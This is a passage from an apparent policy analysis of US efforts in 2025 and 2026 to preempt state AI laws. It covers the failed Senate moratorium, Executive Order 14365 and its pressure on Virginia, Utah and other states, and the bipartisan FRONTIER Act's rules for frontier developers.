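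Far fewer senators opposed a ban than voted to strike it. If every Democrat voted to strike it, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. He had a motive to say so, but the Center for American Progress, which fought the moratorium, also rejects the idea that almost all senators oppose banning state AI laws. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, supporters of a ban had little to gain by voting for one that was going to fail. Republican leaders also had no votes to spare on the larger bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50 with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

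Democrats opposed the moratorium from the start, so Republican opposition decided the outcome. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and including those of Utah, Georgia and Tennessee, asked Congress to remove it (Axios, *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, 2025). In their letter, they praised the rest of the bill but warned that this part threatened to undo states' work to protect citizens from the misuse of AI (Republican governors, 2025). Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the moratorium.

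Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. On the right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis used Bannon's show to attack the compromise as a gift to technology lobbyists.

Much of the technology industry and the White House's technology advisers supported the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the measure the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in May that he could hardly imagine how to comply with 50 sets of rules.

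Blackburn broke with her party to defend state laws for children and performers, and frontier safety played little part in her decision. A ban limited to frontier developers would have left those laws in place, so it might well have met less Republican resistance.

### The case for a pause, and what the text left out

Supporters argued that a pause would produce better rules, even if they came later. The Technology Councils of North America, a group of regional trade associations, wanted "breathing room" for Congress to develop federal standards. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute said the moratorium put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

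This argument is strongest for rules that become hard to change. A legislature that regulates a young technology has to guess which definitions and duties will make sense later. Companies then hire staff to meet those duties, consultants sell the required assessments, and officials organize their work around the rule. All of these people then have a reason to keep the rule, even if it turns out to be a bad one. Bullock opposed the moratorium but concedes that early regulation can lock in mistakes, and that this strengthens the case for early preemption.

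State AI laws have so far been fairly easy to change. Colorado and New York both rewrote theirs before companies had to comply. Lock-in would come later, so these two cases do not rule it out.

Congress would also learn much less from state AI laws during a pause, because nobody could enforce them. The National Retail Federation supported the moratorium but said that there was much to learn from states already regulating AI.

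The more damaging reply is that the text did not require Congress to use the time. It set no deadline for a federal law and did not require any agency to write rules, and the ban would have continued even if Congress did nothing. Scott Wiener, author of California's SB 1047, wrote that Congress was "quite capable of failing to act" while banning the states from acting (Fortune, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum" across many areas of technology policy.

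The history of privacy legislation supports the critics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), disagreement over preemption has blocked recent attempts to pass a federal privacy law, while states have continued to pass their own. Each new state law at least gave companies more reason to bargain for a federal one. Under the moratorium, a company that disliked a proposed federal rule could have lobbied against it without facing new state rules in the meantime.

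The length of the ban also counts against the supporters' argument that it would give Congress time to act. A ban passed in July 2025 would have lasted until the middle of 2035, and even the compromise would have run until 2030. Ten years before the vote, nobody had built a transformer, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. An 18-month pause that ended unless Congress passed a law would have suited that aim better. A ten-year ban without conditions looks more like a decision to leave AI largely unregulated.

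### The defense bill in November and December

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that Republicans were considering preemption for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, notes that lawmakers often add unrelated measures to the bill. Because Congress passes it every year, members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept that provision for the sake of the rest.

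President Trump endorsed the plan the next day and called for "one Federal Standard". A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked a day later, and Lutnick immediately used it to pressure Congress, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*. House leaders reportedly asked the White House to delay the order so they could keep negotiating.

Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill could be filibustered, so preemption again needed Democratic votes. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill". Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, also opposed adding it to his bill. Sanders objected again, as did the Republican governors of Florida and Utah. On November 26, Matsui (2025) and other House members wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose any new moratorium in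 the bill.

Supporters of preemption had little to offer these opponents. By late November, they had not published the text of their proposal, so Democrats could not tell what federal protections, if any, they would get in return for their votes. Republicans failed to get preemption into the defense bill, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

The need for 60 votes may alone explain the failure, but Rogers's opposition suggests that preemption would have struggled even without a filibuster. Must-pass bills attract unrelated provisions, but their managers have a strong reason to keep out any that might prevent passage.

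### Effects on the pace of state and federal rules

States continued to legislate during the first moratorium's roughly seven weeks before Congress. Maine enacted a law on June 12 requiring companies to disclose chatbots that consumers might mistake for people. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that month, and Texas enacted TRAIGA.

Colorado's postponement is the best candidate for a delay caused by the proposed moratorium, but it came in August, after the moratorium had failed. Fu and Phillips-Robins review the outcomes in Colorado, Virginia and Texas without attributing any of them to the moratorium. In California, Wiener may have waited for the Senate vote before strengthening SB 53, though he gave a different reason.

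There is no good evidence that any state hurried a bill because of the moratorium. It would have blocked enforcement of old laws as well as new ones, so it gave states no reason to hurry. Maine, for example, gained no protection from it by acting in June instead of the following year. A moratorium that spared existing laws would have given states a reason to hurry, because they could have protected their rules by passing them before it took effect.

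Seven weeks is a short time in which to look for an effect, and many legislatures had finished their sessions or were about to. There is also no record of bills that legislators decided not to write. The evidence therefore rules out a general halt in state lawmaking, but not the possibility that a few legislators decided to wait without saying so. The November attempt is even less informative, because few legislatures were meeting and no public text specified which laws were at risk.

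The defeats had a clearer effect on bargaining in Congress. Bullock concluded in November that a new moratorium had no realistic chance without substantive federal policy. Trump's language had moved in that direction, with his November post calling for a federal standard that "protects children", while the summer's text had offered only a pause. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had promised after the July vote to keep working toward preemption.

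Opponents drew two different lessons. The Center for American Progress asked for a strong federal floor and said that any preemption should come with enforceable federal protections, which are possible terms for a deal. But opponents had won twice without conceding anything. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted by Transformer, thought that public opinion was turning against AI and that supporters were rushing because their chance of success was shrinking. Opponents who agreed with him had good reason to wait for a better offer.

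After the July vote, Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let Congress work together on a national framework, but Congress passed none that year. The defeats made it more likely that any successful preemption bill would contain safety rules, but they created no deadline for the parties to agree.

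## Federal pressure on states without a new statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, but the department missed the March 11, 2026 deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the same deadline for a statement on when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. It proposed one on July 1, sixteen weeks late.

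Some legislatures reacted to the order before any agency had carried out its part. Virginia's House committee on technology began shelving AI bills in February 2026, when Commerce had not yet identified which state laws it considered onerous.

### What the order tells agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs federal officials to use powers they supposedly already have.

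| Instruction | Legal power claimed | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general forms a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | Constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, or any other ground | January 10, 2026 | The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April; no ruling on its claims |
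| Commerce lists onerous state laws | Its existing authority over communications policy | March 11, 2026 | Missed; no sign of a list by late November |
| Commerce makes states with listed laws ineligible for some BEAD broadband money | The statute that created BEAD | March 11, 2026 | Missed; states were still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
| All agencies consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | Each program's own statute | None | No sign by June that the administration had withheld money |
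| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard that preempts state ones | None named | 90 days after Commerce's list | Depends on the missing list |
| The FTC explains when its statute preempts state laws | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; still a proposal in late November |

The order also asked White House advisers to recommend legislation to Congress, which they did in March 2026. The advisers could not propose preempting state child safety laws, but this exception does not cover the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so a state could not be sure that a chatbot law for minors was safe from either.

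The order's BEAD condition and FCC timetable both depend on Commerce's list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had not published the list, and attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of writing novel policies that would survive in court. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's federal moves does not mention a list.

The lack of a published list may have deterred states more than a list would have. A published list would have shown most states that their laws were safe and given the others a specific decision to challenge. Without one, legislators had to guess whether a bill would cost their state money.

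### The task force and the broadband money

Companies could bring many of the task force's cases themselves. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, noted that no company had yet challenged the most prominent state AI laws on the ground that existing federal regulations preempt them, and took this as a sign that the task force would find few good cases. He also expected the interstate commerce argument to fail against frontier safety laws. In *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which supplies the balancing test, the Supreme Court expressly distinguished the Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes from state safety legislation.

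The threat to funding was more serious. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of BEAD money will remain after states have paid for construction. States had planned to spend this "non-deployment" money on related projects, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, withdrew its approval of those plans in June 2025. The order would deny the money to any state with a listed law, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

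States would have a reasonable case against such a condition. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not tell NTIA to use the money against unrelated state laws. To link the two, the order asserts that differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, but an AI developer's published safety plan seems unlikely to obstruct them. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that tied transportation grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement. It held that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

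However, the BEAD statute makes a challenge harder. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the law that courts usually use to review arbitrary agency action. In suits under the BEAD statute, courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that standard by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concludes that nobody knows who would win, and that the prospect of losing the money for years could deter even a state that expected to win eventually.

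By autumn, NTIA was still withholding most of this money from every state, whatever its AI laws. Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 3, the administration announced that states would use some of the money for a new round of construction (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). NTIA said the next day that guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By September 30, six senators from both parties had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to demand that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

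States that dropped AI bills to protect this money had therefore gained little by the end of September, though they may still benefit if NTIA applies the condition. One of the six senators, Mark Warner, represents Virginia, where legislators had shelved AI bills seven months earlier.

### The FTC's theory of preemption

The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency thinks AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems pursue the users' own goals as accurately as they can. In its view, a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal deceives its users. A state law requiring the deception would not excuse it, and would give way because it conflicts with the federal ban. Ordinary AI errors do not count as deception because they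 are unintended.

For example, a vendor might stop its hiring software from marking down applicants with gaps in employment because it fears liability in Colorado if the software ranks mothers lower. Under the FTC's theory, unless the vendor discloses this change, it deceives an employer who expects rankings based only on predicted performance. An inconspicuous line in the terms of service may not be enough disclosure.

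But if the vendor discloses the change prominently, it deceives nobody and can obey both Colorado and the FTC. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could instead argue that a law like Colorado's is an obstacle to the federal ban, because it pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is weaker because it relies on a prediction about how companies will respond to a state law that does not require them to hide anything.

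The theory also fits Colorado's laws poorly. Bullock, who considers the state's 2024 act a bad law, points out that it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any false output. He found no earlier case in which the FTC used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The replacement act of May 2026 dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, but the FTC objects that the new act might still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

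Civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the statement. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that has opposed each of these federal moves, argues that the FTC has not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the statement violates the First Amendment because it makes the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. If courts accept xAI's argument against Colorado that AI outputs are protected speech, the FTC will also find it harder to police those outputs.

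Even a final statement would not bind courts, but companies could cite it when they challenge a state law. Until a court rules, the statement may also add to companies' costs. A company that changes its system to reduce legal risk in Colorado would have to consider whether the change creates legal risk under federal law, which is the kind of uncertainty preemption is supposed to remove.

### Whether the administration needs Congress

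The main legal objection to the order is that only Congress can decide to displace state law. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal agency can preempt state law through regulations only if Congress has authorized it to make them.

The administration responds that it is using authority Congress has already granted. The FTC argues that Congress banned deceptive practices in the FTC Act, and that the Constitution makes this ban superior to any conflicting state law. It does not claim to be making new preemptive law. The order cites the BEAD statute for its funding condition and leaves judges to decide the task force's claims. The order presents these steps as temporary, "until such a national standard exists".

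This answer is sound in general, since an old statute can preempt a new state law, but it is weak here because none of the statutes deals with AI. The problem is clearest in the FCC's assignment. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, which AI models are not, and the order names no other source of power. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who calls attempts to stretch that act to cover state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

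### Virginia postpones its bills

The clearest evidence that the order stopped state legislation comes from Virginia. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House of Delegates' technology committee, set three tests for AI bills. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), a bill could not conflict with the state's data protection act, cost the state much money or clash with Trump's order.

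Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) lists three of the bills that the committee postponed until 2027: HB 635, which would have restricted companion chatbots; SB 796, a similar bill for minors; and SB 586, which would have stopped health insurers from relying only on AI for decisions. Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic sponsor of HB 635, blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions". She had expected her bill to be safe because it dealt with child safety, but then the White House attacked a Utah bill on the same subject.

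Tara Durant, the Republican sponsor of SB 796, was angry about the delay. In an interview for WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026), she asked, "Can these children wait another day?" and said her answer was no.

After a group that included the governor's office reviewed AI bills for their risk to BEAD money, Hayes also withdrew his own bill against bots that buy up concert tickets. "My own bill, among the collaborative group, was flagged," he told WHRO (*Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He turned another of his bills, which would have set up a certification scheme for trusted AI providers, into a study.

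Virginia may have overestimated how much federal money a bill on ticket bots would put at risk, though the amount was still large. Hayes gave three figures: $300 million, more than $800 million and $1.48 billion. The last is roughly the state's whole BEAD allocation, but the order threatens only non-deployment money, which Cardinal News says may exceed $800 million.

Hayes had other reasons for delay. He told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". Saddam Salim, the Democratic senator behind SB 586, said in February that the concerns about funding were real, but by May he suspected that colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. He thought Virginia could have passed the bills and sued if the administration withheld the money.

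Salim may be right about some of his colleagues. But a chairman who only wanted an excuse to block other people's bills would not have needed to withdraw his own. The order probably caused the loss of the ticket bill and helped delay the others, though some of those might have stalled anyway.

The legislature did pass milder measures, including an AI safety advisory board, programs against AI fraud and a study of AI policies at the state's colleges. It also passed a bill from Sam Rasoul, a Democratic delegate, that asks the education department to collect data and write guidance on AI in schools. Rasoul had wanted a mandate, but said that "our goal with this bill is not to encroach on the EO".

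### Utah's frontier bill dies without a final vote

The White House directly opposed a Utah bill, HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced it in January 2026. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A state House committee recommended it that month.

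The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda" without giving a legal argument or suggesting a change. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks not to move the bill. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them.

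The House set HB 286 aside on a motion by its Republican majority leader and never held a final vote on it. Utah Public Radio (2026) places the memo a few days before that motion. But the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker dates the bill's floor stage to February 5, a week before the memo, and KUER also reported that the bill had stalled at the beginning of the month. If those dates are right, the memo came too late to cause the stall, but the private conversations began at about the same time and could have contributed to it.

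Fiefia blames the administration. In Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he said the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already heard the concerns in it. He added that Congress "not only will not act, they can't act". The bill died even though Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said regulation "should be left to the states".

Utah continued to regulate some uses of AI. Bills on nonconsensual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships kept advancing after the memo, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026). The state also passed a law that year requiring AI developers to embed data in digital content to show whether AI made or altered it.

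Losing HB 286 probably harmed safety less than one might expect from the dispute, because California's SB 53 already makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks. HB 286 would have added child protection plans and allowed a second state to enforce developers' safety commitments. It would also have made Utah the first Republican-led state with a frontier safety law, making it harder to present these laws as a project of Democratic states.

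### Other states that cut, shelved or passed bills

The White House lobbied lawmakers or governors in at least six Republican-led states, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by PYMNTS. Some bills died and others survived in narrower form. The table lists these outcomes separately and includes Illinois, which went ahead.

| Outcome | State and bill | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Died | Utah's HB 286 | White House conversations and memo |
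| Died | Florida's AI "Bill of Rights" | House speaker deferred to Trump |
| Withdrawn | Virginia's bill on ticket bots | Threat to BEAD money |
| Postponed to 2027 | Virginia's HB 635, SB 796 and SB 586 | Threat to BEAD money |
| Narrowed | Virginia's bill on trusted AI providers, now a study | Threat to BEAD money |
| Narrowed | Tennessee's frontier bill | White House request to cut provisions |
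| Passed with a new audit duty | Illinois's SB 315 | General threat in the order |

Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, supported a Florida bill that would have given parents control over children's access to companion chatbots and made companies disclose when customers were dealing with AI. The state House refused to advance it. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that Speaker Daniel Perez said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting.

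A Tennessee state senator said on the Senate floor that the White House had called and asked him to remove several provisions from his child safety and transparency bill (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes the state's frontier bill as gutted after the intervention. The White House also called the sponsor of a Missouri bill that would have made an AI system's owner or operator responsible for the harm it causes. That bill met opposition over the possible loss of $900 million in broadband money. Louisiana lawmakers shelved several AI bills in the same period, according to Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations*, though the timing alone does not show that federal pressure was the reason.

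Some Republicans also objected to these interventions. Republican state lawmakers wrote in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon AI bills, as quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who has sponsored a chatbot bill, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because "it just takes too long".

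Illinois went ahead with its frontier AI law despite the president's warning. The law's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent."

### Campaign money as a second form of pressure

AI companies and their investors can also pressure legislators by spending on elections, which does not depend on any federal power. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

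In November 2025, the network chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblymember, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against one sponsor may also discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, for fear of becoming the next target.

Supporters of AI safety rules have built a smaller network of their own. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First, which planned to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Legislators who sponsor safety bills may therefore attract financial support as well as opposition.

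There is little evidence that this spending changed state bills in 2026. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, though in exchange for amendments that weakened it. Hayes and his colleagues in Virginia cited broadband money, and Fiefia cited the White House. Legislators have good reason not to admit that they fear attack ads, so their silence is weak evidence that the spending had no effect. The November 2026 elections came after most legislatures had finished for the year, so any effect of the results would mainly be on bills in 2027.

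### Whether the pressure chilled, redirected or provoked state laws

The pressure did not reduce state activity overall. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy in June that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some by Republicans. But the order could still have stopped particular bills. The cases in Virginia and Utah are good evidence of a chilling effect, because people who wanted the bills to pass blamed the administration at the time.

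Some evidence also suggests that the pressure redirected states toward narrower subjects. MultiState finds that the administration concentrated on blocking safety requirements like California's and let child protection rules for companion chatbots proceed. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all passed chatbot laws in 2026. But legislators had their own strong reasons to regulate chatbots, especially the deaths of teenagers who had confided in them. Governors had also been rejecting broad AI bills since 2024, well before the order.

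The claim that the order provoked new laws has the least support. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reports that sponsors of major state bills scoffed at the order and that some promised to sue. This shows that they intended to keep legislating, but not that the order caused them to start.

The pressure worked best on states that needed the money or whose leaders did not want to oppose a Republican president. Bullock predicted in December 2025 that Republican-led states would be more likely to give in than rich Democratic ones such as California and New York. The threat to funding could also work on Democrats, as it did in Virginia, which had a Democratic governor and a Democratic committee chairman.

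As a result, the order had little effect on the laws that developers complained about most. California's SB 53 remained in force, and Illinois added a stricter law. The bills that failed in Utah and shrank in Tennessee would have put similar duties on frontier developers in more states, but added little to what those developers already had to do. Virginia's postponed bills on chatbots and health insurance mattered more to the people they covered, because another state's law would not necessarily protect a patient in Virginia. Those patients will wait at least another year for protection, with no federal rule in the meantime.

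## Federal bills that offer safety rules in exchange for preemption

The White House discouraged some states from passing AI laws in early 2026, but it could not repeal existing state laws. Only Congress could do that, and it needed votes from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent months negotiating federal safety rules for the largest AI developers in return for limits on state laws. They released a draft in June and a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

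### What each side wants from the trade

Republicans could not overcome a Senate filibuster alone, so supporters of preemption need Democratic votes. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise even when all three branches of the federal government are involved. In late 2025, LawAI described the need for compromise as an opportunity for people who had waited years for meaningful federal AI policy, since they could demand it in return for supporting preemption.

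Supporters of safety rules want federal powers that states lack. The state frontier laws rely on publication and reporting, and state agencies have little capacity to do more. Bullock argues that AI may pose extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the expertise and constitutional role to handle them. Because the government can't build a competent regulator in a few months, Bullock thinks it should start now. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, also considers federal capacity vital. On this view, a federal law that duplicated California's would still be worth passing.

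In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Trahan wrote that this persuaded her to support a federal bill. On June 12, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers that weren't designed for AI, and that the company got no due process. A developer that fears another such order also has reason to want a statute, which can set deadlines and guarantee a hearing.

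### From the White House framework to the June draft

In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework. Lawmakers in the states with the strongest AI laws criticized its call to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed the framework but warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might end up in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

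Several members of Congress have offered competing proposals. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes a September 2025 House bill that pairs a temporary moratorium with an order for a federal action plan. The bill went to twelve committees but did not advance. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, later drafted a bill that would replace at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her draft also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* did not expect the draft to affect state laws on AI bias, because it broadly preserves generally applicable laws.

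Obernolte and Trahan's June 4 draft of the Great American AI Act was 269 pages long, Mollenkamp reports. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) notes that the draft would have written existing federal programs into law. Its safety provisions would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, and let the center regulate frontier developers. The center would have set minimum standards for the safety documents developers publish and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess how developers handle risk.

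In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It exempted generally applicable laws and post-deployment rules, but it defined development broadly to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

Lawyers disagreed about how many laws this would displace. Some commentators thought it would reach only the frontier safety laws. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect instead of its label, as the Supreme Court did when it treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses. For example, a state might require companies that offer chatbots to keep the chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might find that the law regulates development. DLA Piper's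 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, however, predicts that laws on companion chatbots would survive.

After seven weeks of revising the draft, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill keeps the draft's rules for frontier developers but drops most other subjects and replaces the preemption clause. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows no action by early September beyond referral to two committees.

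### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups by size. Each group has the duties in its own row of the table and in the rows above.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publishes a transparency report with each new model; reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
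| Large frontier developer | Over the last three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publishes and follows a frontier AI framework; hires an outside auditor every year; registers with the Commerce Department; normally reports on risks from internal use of its models every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the last three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hires an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

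The spending test covers some companies that state laws largely miss. A startup that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws, which require one only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue in a single year.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the act to that model.

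The yearly auditor would check whether a developer has followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The IVO's review addresses a weakness in California's SB 53, under which a company can comply by publishing very little. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

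IVOs would judge a developer's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 6 percent, the expected damage is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such chances this precisely, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the result.

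Failing the assessment would not by itself keep a model off the market. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. No clause expressly penalizes a developer for rejecting the advice. Bullock criticized the June draft for a similar gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would make the first decision about whether to release risky models, even though they have a strong incentive to release them.

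The bill also changes assessors' incentives. Bullock thinks that under Illinois's law, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing instead, and makes IVOs immune from suits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for willful misconduct. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This could work better than lawsuits, which come only after a disaster, but it depends on an official being willing to revoke licenses.

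### Emergency orders and penalties

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order is issued. A company could therefore lose the use of its most valuable product for six weeks before a judge considers whether the order was reasonable.

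Developers would benefit in return because no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. That would limit repeats of the Fable 5 episode, although officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison. Most other violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, whereas Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. State attorneys general who opt in to the federal system could sue to enforce it, but a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

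### Which state laws the July bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. It would not preempt generally applicable laws, rules for deployers, protections for minors, or rules on states' own use of AI. This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock recommends.

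The bill's effect on existing state laws depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. If it means enacted after the federal act, California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier laws, but other states can't copy them. If it means additional to the federal duties, all three states lose any duties that go beyond the federal act but could probably keep those that match it.

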